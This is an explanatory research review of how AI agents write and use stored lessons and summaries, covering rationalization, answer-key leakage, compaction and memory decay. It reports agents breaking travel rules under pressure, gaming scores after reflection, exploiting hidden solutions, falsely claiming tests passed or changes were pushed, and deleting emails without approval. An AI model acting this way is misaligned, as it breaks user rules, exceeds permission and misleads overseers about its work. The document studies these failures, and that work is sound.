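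*Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. A model may predict itself well because it has access to its own learned abstractions, without being aware of how it processes a particular input. If so, it could describe its habits correctly but not its reasons on a given occasion. The booking agent might correctly write that it tends to cut steps when its instructions reward brevity, and still give the wrong reason for skipping this page. Its explanation would then deserve more weight than an outside observer's, but less than a record of the decision. A system that uses a different model to write the lessons, as Zhu and colleagues' does to catch errors, may be more independent but lose this insight into the agent's habits.

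### Justifications carried over from the episode

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, so the log often contains a reason for the action, and some systems that write lessons rely on it. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a model traces backwards through the agent's reasoning steps to find the immediate cause of a failure, the recent decisions that allowed it and the root cause. The model analyses successes in much the same way.

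This method is good if the agent's written reasoning gives its real reasons. But *Agentic Large Language Models* reports experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Suppose the booking agent writes during the episode, "The form has validated the date, so I can skip the confirmation page." A careful lesson writer might store the rule "Skip the confirmation page once the form has validated the date." If the agent actually skipped the page for some other reason, the lesson repeats a mistake that was already in the log, even though the writer reported the log accurately. Checking the lesson against the log would not reveal the mistake, because the two agree.

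Agents under pressure can produce justifications of this kind. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents goals that conflicted with strict rules. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel. It searched the train routes, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception." Across the experiments, GPT-4o met 71% of its constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. A GPT-4o judge rated the agents' reasoning for rationalization on a scale from 0 to 5, and the more capable models generally scored higher. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its plan before acting didn't help. Its adherence to the rules fell by 18.0 percentage points instead of 16.6, a difference too small to show that self-criticism made things worse.

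Jiang and Tang call this rationalization, but the flight to Tokyo may not fit the definition used here. The agent said it broke the rule because the trip was urgent. In a control run without the cues of urgency, an agent facing the same deadlock refused to book, so urgency probably was the real reason. The agent's mistake was to treat an absolute rule as negotiable. A lesson from this episode might say, "Allow an exception to the travel policy when a deadline is at risk." That lesson would accurately explain why the agent acted, but it would also teach later agents to break the rule. Jiang and Tang did not study stored lessons, so their work doesn't show how often this would happen.

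Some evidence suggests that justifications can spread from one agent to the next. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), agents learned from one another's code in long chains, and in some chains the written justifications for improper code became more frequent and more persuasive.

### An answer key that became a rule

A lesson can also credit a success to a respectable reason that had little to do with it. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the paper's own system, a memory system for agents. In a task from the WebArena benchmark that used GitLab, a site for hosting code, the agent had to find repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed. The correct answer was "N/A".

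In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lessons could see the answer key. It wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The agent later retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although the right answers were repository names. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

Taken literally, the advice is correct, because "N/A" is the right answer if no repository passes the threshold. On the three later tasks some repositories did pass, so the advice did not apply. But the lesson apparently gave no way to check whether any had passed. The writer got the answer from the key, and the rule made it look like the result of a search. A reader who didn't know this would probably see nothing wrong with the lesson.

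A later version produced a lesson about how to search: open the list of projects, select the user's own, sort them by stars and verify the counts. With this lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at the same three tasks, and at a fourth related task.

Song and colleagues warn that the later version made two changes at once. It left lucky successes out when it compared attempts, and it stopped showing the lesson writer the answer key. The case therefore can't show how much either change contributed. The account also gives no results for these tasks without a lesson. The agent without memory failed all eight attempts on four other GitLab tasks in the paper, so the bad lesson may not have caused all 24 failures here.

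### Comparing eight attempts at the same task

The current version of Hippo is meant to identify successes that shouldn't become lessons. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory. A judge model then labels each run a failure, a genuine success or a "fluke," meaning that the answer was accepted but the reasoning or checking behind it was inadequate. A model writes a reflection on every failure and fluke, but not on genuine successes.

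Next, a model compares the runs. The comparison depends on

ρ = n_c / N

where N is the number of attempts and n_c is the number of genuine successes. If ρ is 1, the memory stays as it is. If most attempts succeeded, the model turns the mistakes in the others into warnings. If only a few succeeded, it looks for the decisions that set them apart, and if half did, it writes down both a strategy and a trap to avoid. If none did, it may only describe failures that the reflections and the judge's diagnoses document. Finally, a model compares the new lesson with similar ones in the store, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts by stating when each lesson applies.

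Comparing runs helps rule out reasons that are merely plausible. If the agent succeeds just as often without the step that supposedly made the difference, that step probably wasn't the reason. The eight runs may still differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest a cause but not prove it.

Hippo did better than the alternatives with all four models that Song and colleagues tried on WebArena:

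| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 37.3% | 43.6% |

Further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that comparing attempts accounts for much of the gain. A version that summarized each attempt separately succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, worse than with no memory, while a version that compared the attempts succeeded on 70.1%. Both versions only added lessons, without revising them, but the stored lessons may also have differed in number and length.

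How much the fluke label helps is less clear. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points on the five websites. But this also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failures, which may have mattered more than the fluke label.

Many of the flukes were also fairly crude. The judge flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted runs as flukes. In 192 of these, the answer key was "N/A" and the agent had given no final answer, which the automatic scoring accepted as a match. Spotting these runs is useful because a lesson drawn from one could teach the agent to give up early, but it is easier than spotting a wrong reason behind a complete answer. In an audit of 200 accepted runs, people reached a clear verdict on 94 of the flagged runs and confirmed 86 as flukes.

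The answer key still has some influence on the lessons, because on WebArena the judge sees the key and its diagnoses go to the models that write them. In one task, the agent had to find how much a customer had spent on food-related shopping in a certain month. All eight attempts failed. According to the diagnoses, the agent had missed some items and left out their share of the shipping cost. Hippo turned this into a lesson about including shipping. On a later question about home decoration, every attempt without memory gave $260.69 and failed, while every attempt with the lesson gave $265.69 and succeeded. On another question of the same kind, the agent used the lesson, divided the shipping cost equally and failed all eight times.

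The judge may have found how the benchmark's designers calculate spending, or just a calculation that gave the known answer and happened to work on one later task but not on another. This is the same weakness as in the GitLab case, because a model given the right answer can usually produce a reason for it. ReasoningBank also had the keys in this comparison, so Hippo's lead over it doesn't come from access alone. But the results don't show how well Hippo would work on WebArena without the keys.

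Repeated attempts also help without any lessons. On four of the websites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of individual attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. Hippo's average on the same sites works out to 71.8% per attempt. Song and colleagues conclude that a memory system should beat simple retries under the same conditions before anyone credits its lessons.

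### Reflections about gaming the score

An agent can also succeed by gaming the score, and reflection can help it discover how. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks on which only improper behaviour earned a high score, such as reporting unfinished work as finished. After each low score, they asked the model to reflect and try again. On one task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the score in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Rates for the other models reached 97%. The models are now old, but the study is an early demonstration that written reflections can lead an agent to a strategy it would otherwise hardly ever try.

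If the reflections stated the strategy openly, they would be accurate, and a person who read them would know what to expect. The paper prints one that does, in which the model plans to claim that a checklist is complete. On the next attempt, the model makes that claim. But McKee-Reid and colleagues selected this example for illustration, and they had already fine-tuned the model on successful gaming of easier tasks. They say that in many cases the reasoning was less coherently deceptive, and that the model sometimes tried to finish the work instead. They don't report how many reflections stated the plan openly, so the study doesn't show whether such reflections tend to disclose the real strategy or disguise it.

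*BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents had taken improper shortcuts on machine-learning tasks. In 42.7% of them, the agent identified the shortcut in its own text but presented it as a successful strategy. In a further 16.6%, the agent questioned whether its method was valid. A model classified the text, which came from the runs themselves rather than from stored lessons. Still, someone writing lessons from the larger group would find the shortcut accurately described and recommended, so an auditor looking only for concealment would miss the problem.

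Agents can also keep gaming a task once they have found a way to do it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of ten Wordle games, in which they kept their memory from game to game and could access the hidden solution. Once a model had used the solution, it almost always did so again. The finding doesn't show whether the agents described the trick honestly in their memory. Some of the persistence may also come from differences between models, since one that cheats in an early game may be more inclined to cheat anyway.

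### Tests of the lessons themselves

Few studies directly test whether stored lessons are rationalizations. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes close by examining what happens when a model writes a lesson about an outcome that was pure chance. Nakayashiki looked for earlier studies with this design, though not systematically, and found none.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. One had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the other in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experiment set the result to either a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. In a fresh session, the same model chose a tool for the next run. Its prompt contained the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the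 last run.

After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. After a success of the better tool, both figures were 0.1%. The effect of the lesson, allowing for any effect of the outcome itself, was therefore

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

In half of the tasks, the record stated that failures were independent, one-off events, which ruled out a lasting fault. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in tasks where the record didn't say whether failures were one-off. Nakayashiki cautions that this comparison is between different tasks and doesn't test the effect of the statement itself.

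The writing instructions may be part of the cause. After a failure, ReasoningBank's instructions tell the model to think about why the run failed and to prefer concrete recovery procedures, which encourages it to find a fault even when there was none. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other tool after an error within a run, then applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 called one failure "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions for successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, the rate of bad choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

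After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time when it had its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

When the worse tool happened to succeed, the lesson had almost no effect on later choices. The models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is evidence against the idea that agents readily draw a rule from a lucky success, at least when they can see a long record that contradicts the rule. The agent in the GitLab case apparently had no such record. The scripted agent also gave no reason for choosing the worse tool, so the lesson writer had no justification to copy. If the agent had argued for its bad choice, the lesson might have been more persuasive.

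Nakayashiki measured what the models chose next but did not test whether the reasons in their lessons were true. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also judges lessons by their effects. Before storing a lesson, its method compares the agent's performance with and without it, including on tasks the agent has already solved. This can expose a harmful lesson, but a lesson that gives a false reason would pass if it did no harm. To measure rationalization, researchers would need to plant the real reason for an action, such as a reward for finishing quickly. They could confirm its effect by removing it, then count how many of the agents' lessons mention it.

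## What is lost when a long episode becomes a few sentences

A lesson can mislead even if everything in it is true. In another invented episode, the booking agent tries the main site twice one morning and gets a message that the site is down for maintenance until noon. It switches to the mobile site and books the room there. Then it writes: "The booking went through on the mobile site. Use the mobile site for bookings."

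The first sentence is accurate, and the advice was good that morning. But the lesson leaves out the two failed attempts, so a reader can't tell why the agent switched. It also leaves out the maintenance message, so the agent may keep using the mobile site long after the main one is back. If a model later merges this lesson with one about ordering lunch, the result could be "Use mobile sites for bookings and orders," even if the lunch supplier's mobile site doesn't take orders.

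Many different episodes could have produced the same two-sentence lesson, so a reader can't tell from the lesson alone which one took place. Some loss is unavoidable, because a lesson that kept everything would be as long as the episode itself. The loss does harm when a later reader needs the missing details.

### What coding agents leave out of their reports

The largest measurement of such omissions comes from the messages that coding agents write to developers at the end of a session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own code. A session can leave three records. The agent writes the plan, which describes what it intends to do, and the report, which is its last message to the developer. The software around the agent records the log, which lists the actions the agent took, 355,942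 across all sessions.

To compare the three, the researchers turned each into a sequence of action types, such as reading a file, writing to a file or running a command. They used a language model to extract the planned steps and the claims from the agent's prose. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|

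Here L is the log, R is the report, and |L| is the number of actions in the log. Each claim can match at most one action.

The repair index shows whether the report looks more like the plan, P, or more like the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. A positive index means that the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare this with divergence, which measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

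Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

A small invented session shows how the measures work.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit the login code, run the tests |
| Log | Run the tests, read the settings, read the login code, fetch a web page, read a second file, edit the login code, read a third file, edit the second file, read two more files |
| Report | "I read the settings, edited the login code and ran the tests." |

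The three claims match three of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The report has the same order as the plan, so LCS(R, P) is 3. The log contains "read, edit" in that order but no test run after an edit, so LCS(R, L) is 2. The repair index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3, and divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Every claim in the report is true, but a developer would assume that the agent tested the new code, when it had only tested the old code.

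In the real sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action taken in the session. They scored the list with F1, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls when the list contains wrong actions or misses real ones. The average score, which they call recoverability, was 0.202. The invented session would score 0.46, because all three listed actions are right but the other seven are missing.

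Reports were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to omit something in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report did little to predict those changes.

The median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But it rose with divergence (b = 0.771, 95% CI 0.648 to 0.895), so a session with 0.5 more divergence would have a repair index about 0.39 higher. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents keep to their plans, their reports follow what they did, but when agents depart from their plans, their reports drift back toward the plan.

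### How much the coding figures can support

The omission figure depends heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions must have an omission figure of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A claim such as "I updated all 39 files" covers a lot of work but counts as one match. If a developer made several requests in one session, the last message may also cover only the last request. So the figure measures how little of the log reaches the final message, but not whether the developer needed the rest.

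Part of the drift toward the plan follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the whole plan appears in the log. Anything the report shares with the plan then appears in the log too, so the repair index can't be above zero. In general,

Rep ≤ (|P| / |R|) × Div

because each planned step that is missing from the log can cost the report at most one match. The highest possible index therefore rises with divergence, and some upward slope would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when they wrote reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, which left the slope at 0.731, but this doesn't remove the ceiling. Repeating the analysis with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the slope it explains. The ceiling doesn't force the index to be positive, though, and in the sessions with the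 most divergence the typical report did fit the plan better than the log.

The study gives no reliable count of false claims. When simple matching rules couldn't place a claim, a language model judged whether the log supported it. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 66 and a human coder accepted 36. Their agreement was 0.185 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's figure of 35.3% for unsupported claims. The same model supplied some of the matches behind the omission figure, but the researchers argue that its leniency could only make reports look more complete than they were.

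The human coder did find some clear cases. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them. Another wrote that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

These reports are all messages to users, not stored lessons, so they apply to lessons only by analogy. A lesson has a different purpose, and its writer may use its few sentences to describe the step that mattered most. But a lesson also reduces a long trajectory to a few claims, and its writer can often see the agent's original plan.

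Some direct evidence shows that stored lessons can repeat a plan. In *Evidence Over Plans* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a strong model attempts a task up to seven times and rewrites a memo after each failure. When it succeeds, a model turns the record into a written skill for weaker models to use. Skills that copied earlier plans, without any outside signal to update them, did worse than skills written without attempting the task. Skills also helped less when successive memos grew more alike.

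Zhou and colleagues also measured compression, dividing the length of the agent's recorded output by the length of the skill. For most of the weaker models, gains were smaller when compression was heavier. The researchers attribute this to the loss of useful details, but task difficulty could also explain it, since harder tasks tend to produce longer records and may benefit least from any skill.

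### Advice without its conditions

The lesson about the mobile site left out the condition that made its advice good. Agents lose conditions in a similar way when they summarize an unfinished task. When a session approaches the limit on the model's input, the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from that, a process called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions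 with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but other models also dropped instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long histories and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of a set of 126 constraints from real coding tasks. Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% on one dataset when the history was a tenth as long.

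Other information survives much better. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their working memory. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests that constraints are lost more often because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly. A benchmark that scores the finished task may miss the loss. The same paper found large differences between agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost an average of 2.73 out of three rules at each compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

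Much like these constraints, the condition under which a lesson applies can be left out, and nothing goes wrong until the agent meets a case where the condition doesn't hold. Software that retrieves memories by similarity may still select that lesson. In tests reported in *RaMem* (2026), an existing memory system ranked a memory from a related but incompatible situation first in 44% to 54% of examples, depending on the model.

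Language models also tend to broaden the claims they summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a statement about a certain number of cases into a general one, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Three of the ten models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. All ten models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

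The three changes are still a useful guide to what happens in a lesson. An agent might begin with "My search with the date filter found nothing," turn this into "Searches with the date filter find nothing," and end with "Don't use the date filter." The last step is an error in a summary of a scientific paper, but the purpose of a lesson is to give such advice. The agent therefore has to go beyond what happened, and it can only do so well if it keeps track of how much evidence it has.

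A summary can also leave out doubt. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) defines an outcome in which a memory keeps a claim but loses its source or uncertainty, so that a suggestion becomes a fact or a standing rule. For example, "The date may have been wrong" would become "The date was wrong."

### One rule for many cases

Merging lessons can create a rule that is right for some of the original cases and wrong for the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They gave GPT-5.4 the same 19 puzzles, of six kinds, ten times, along with correct solutions. The model updated its memory after each puzzle.

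At the end, the memory held one rule, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The rule was internally consistent and suited one kind of puzzle. But on a new puzzle that required erasing every object of a certain colour, the model got none of the ten test grids right with this memory and all ten without it.

An auditor who traced the rule to its source would find a correct solution. To see the problem, the auditor would also need to know about the five other kinds of puzzle, but the memory contained nothing about them.

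### Lessons rewritten from earlier lessons

These losses can build up when a model writes new lessons from old ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of the problem. The first, brevity bias, is the tendency of repeated revision to produce short, generic instructions. The paper cites work on prompts for writing software tests, where revision kept producing versions of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected." The second, context collapse, is a sudden loss of content when a model rewrites the whole memory at once.

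One example of context collapse comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps all its lessons in a single document. It was running on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. By step 60 the document had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document as 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no memory. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses occur.

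Zhang, Lin and colleagues report a similar event in ALFWorld, the simulated household. In one step, GPT-5-nano replaced 50 lessons with a ten-part procedure, cutting the memory from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The largest of three models that used the memory completed 37 of 48 tasks with the lessons, 24 with the procedure, and 19 with no memory.

Gradual losses are harder to notice because each new version resembles the one before. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano rewrote the memory 200 times. By the end, 21 of the memory's 38 lessons opened with advice to light objects with the desk lamp. That advice was sound for tasks that involved looking at something under a lamp, but those were only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The memory had also lost a tip that an agent can cool an object without putting it inside the fridge.

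A stored lesson about a puzzle changed more subtly over 50 rewrites. The task was to recolour the largest object, and the first version of the lesson included "max size." In the last version, this had become the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute." The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't specify which attribute to use. Agents may ignore some lessons because the wording is this vague.

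A rule can keep its votes after edits have removed its specific advice. In *ExpeL*, rules gain votes when the model endorses or edits them. One rule began as advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. After 200 rounds, it had become an instruction to prioritize actions that "directly advance the current subgoal," which any agent would do anyway. By then it had 99 votes, most of them cast for earlier versions. An auditor who took votes as a sign of reliability would trust this rule more than any other in the store.

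Case studies like these can't show how much harm repeated rewriting does overall. The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly measured the harm from repeatedly compacting the same memory. The best-known result in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' paper is that GPT-5.4's score fell from 100% to about 54% on the 19 puzzles, all previously solved without memory. Some of that fall is probably due to the choice of puzzles, because a model that has solved a puzzle once won't always solve it again.

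A larger test on 33 puzzles contains a fairer comparison. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 55.1% with a memory built from one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% with a memory built from ten passes. The agent had a memory in both cases, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the difference. When the model wrote its lessons also mattered, even though it learned from the same solutions. Accuracy averaged 70.0% when it wrote them from all 19 original puzzles together and 55.8% when it updated the memory after each puzzle.

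To find out which part of the process causes the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its memory after each of 400 puzzles. They then tested it on new puzzles.

| What the memory contained | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
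| Lessons that it added without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Past solutions described in words | 70.4% |
| Past solutions as program code | 76.6% |

The paper concludes that rewriting old lessons does the most damage, but its table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding changes to old lessons raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons from the model while it wrote new ones added another 20 points. This suggests that the model went wrong mainly by fitting new cases to what it had already written. The effect may depend on how often the model updates its memory, because hiding the old lessons lowered accuracy when updates came after every eight puzzles.

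On these puzzles, a first summary may lose very little information, and most of the damage comes from later updates. Lessons written without sight of the old ones did about as well as past solutions described in words. The paper infers that the model does lose information the first time it writes a lesson, because even the best lessons scored below 76.6%, but that figure is for past solutions stored as program code.

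Stronger models don't avoid the problem entirely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four recent models decide how to manage their own memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80% with it, and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, a net gain of eight points. Comparing a final score with the best earlier one exaggerates the decline, since the best score is partly luck, but GPT-5.5 also finished ten points below its score without memory.

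Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide the memory into separate entries to prevent collapse. A model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the store, so no single step can erase everything. Their system, ACE, improved on the alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. But in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' tests, ACE's score on AppWorld fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. Separate entries may prevent a sudden collapse without preventing a gradual decline.

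Losing details can also be a sign that the agent has learned. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson that began as a single action with a desk lamp in one episode. Later episodes with other objects confirmed it, and the memory eventually dropped the list of objects and kept the general lesson. An ordinary episode about a remote control shrank to one item in a list of completed tasks, and then its details disappeared.

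The same paper describes a memory in which the explanation of a failure changed. Early searches for an apple and a potato had used up all the agent's actions without finding either. After later searches succeeded, the memory was revised to attribute the early failures to the number of actions that searching takes. The new explanation may be better than the old one, since it draws on more episodes. But if the details of the early searches have faded like those of the remote control, the agent can check the explanation only if the software has kept the original trajectories.

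## Experiments that alter or remove lessons

An agent may have a lesson in its memory and never use it. Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested for this by altering the stored experience in several memory systems and rerunning the agents.

They tested experience faithfulness, which they define as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on the experience in its prompt. An agent is faithful to its lessons if altering the lessons changes its decisions, and the same test applies to its stored trajectories.

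Faithfulness in this sense doesn't depend on whether the lesson is true. An agent that obeys a false lesson is fully faithful. Low faithfulness is therefore not always a fault in the agent, which may have recognized a bad lesson and set it aside. But low faithfulness does rule out using the lesson to explain the agent's behaviour, since a lesson that makes no difference to behaviour can't explain it.

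The study covered nine environments and four memory systems, three of which appeared earlier. The fourth, G-Memory, gives a team of agents one shared memory.

| System | Experience in the prompt | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Trajectories and lessons | HotpotQA, ALFWorld, WebShop |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Past problems with answers, and lessons | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Game of 24, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (physics and engineering) |
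| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | WebArena |
| G-Memory | Trajectories and lessons | FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), ALFWorld |

The number of language models tested is 13 in the abstract but different in the body of the paper. The detailed results discussed here come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family, all now old.

### How the researchers altered the experience

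Zhao and colleagues illustrate their changes with an ExpeL agent that searches Wikipedia to find out how the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. Before any change, the prompt contains an earlier trajectory in which the agent was asked whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first, searched for both names, and correctly answered Sheppard. The prompt also contains two lessons: look up the exact name or title when search results conflict, and add context to a search that keeps returning the wrong thing.

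| What changes | Name of the change | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Empty | The line that introduces the examples stays, with nothing under it |
| Trajectory | Shuffle | The same steps appear in random order, so the agent answers before it searches |
| Trajectory | Irrelevant | A question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, searches for two mathematicians, and the answer "yes" |
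| Lessons | Empty | The line that introduces the lessons stays, with nothing under it |
| Lessons | Corrupt | Tags such as CORRUPTED_561 replace some of the words |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | Remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Lessons | Filler | Dots, asterisks and dollar signs |

The corrupted lessons remain largely readable. The paper describes corruption as inverting causal relations, altering conditions or replacing verbs, but its printed example does none of these. In the first lesson, the tags replace the words "or" and "title", but the advice to look up the exact name is intact. An agent that read this lesson carefully and followed it would behave much as before, so an unchanged success rate would not show that the agent ignores its lessons.

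The irrelevant trajectory has the opposite problem, because it also demonstrates bad behavior. The agent in it searches for people who have nothing to do with the question, then answers "yes" to a question about a place. The irrelevant lessons are harmless remarks that no agent could act on. The changes to trajectories were therefore harsher than the changes to lessons, which may explain part of any gap between their effects.

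### Trajectories matter more than lessons

ExpeL's prompts contain both trajectories and lessons. With ExpeL, GPT-4o depended strongly on the trajectories, while changes to the lessons had inconsistent effects. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, showed the same pattern on HotpotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop. Agents sometimes did better when their lessons were damaged or missing.

To check whether agents had overlooked the lessons only because they also had trajectories, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on four WebArena sites. Corrupted, irrelevant and filler lessons lowered success only a little. On the shopping and shop-management sites, the Qwen models sometimes did as well or slightly better with the altered lessons. Trajectories therefore can't be the only reason agents overlook lessons.

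G-Memory's agents get trajectories from examples written by people and from their team's earlier runs. The effects were uneven, as the results for Qwen3-235B on ALFWorld show. The task counts are calculated from the percentages and the test's total of 134 tasks.

| Change | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 105 |
| Filler in place of the lessons | 77.6% | 104 |
| The team's own trajectories removed | 71.6% | 96 |
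| Irrelevant text in place of the human-written examples | 47.8% | 64 |

The team completed one fewer task with filler and 41 fewer with spoiled human-written examples. But people wrote those examples, so the largest drop doesn't show that agents rely on their own experience. Removing the team's own runs led to nine fewer completed tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can also see from trajectories which commands the environment accepts. Without trajectories, it may fail because it gets the format wrong, even if it would have learned nothing else from them.

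The gap between trajectories and lessons also persisted across Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. It appears in enough systems and models that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but it is harder to establish whether the gap means that agents ignore their lessons.

### Why meaningless symbols did almost as well as lessons

In the ReasoningBank results, removing the lessons lowered success, as one would expect if agents used them, but replacing them with meaningless symbols hardly lowered it. The symbols contain no strategy, so the agent must have kept something else useful that it lost when the lessons were removed.

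The wording of the original ReasoningBank prompt suggests what this might be. Above the retrieved lessons, Ouyang and colleagues instruct the agent to discuss, at every step, whether to use each memory item before acting. An agent given filler instead of lessons still has items to discuss, while an agent with empty memory slots has none and may not receive the instruction at all. If this deliberation itself helps, filler would preserve much of the benefit of memory.

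The benefit of a memory system can be split accordingly. Let S be the success rate. Then

S(lessons) − S(no memory) = [S(lessons) − S(filler)] + [S(filler) − S(no memory)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the lessons' content, and the second measures the effect of everything that comes with them, including the instruction to deliberate. Comparing an agent with memory to one without gives only the sum of the two, as in the 8.3-point gain that Ouyang and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that most of that gain might come from the second bracket. A researcher could test this by giving one agent the instruction to deliberate without any lessons, and another the lessons without the instruction.

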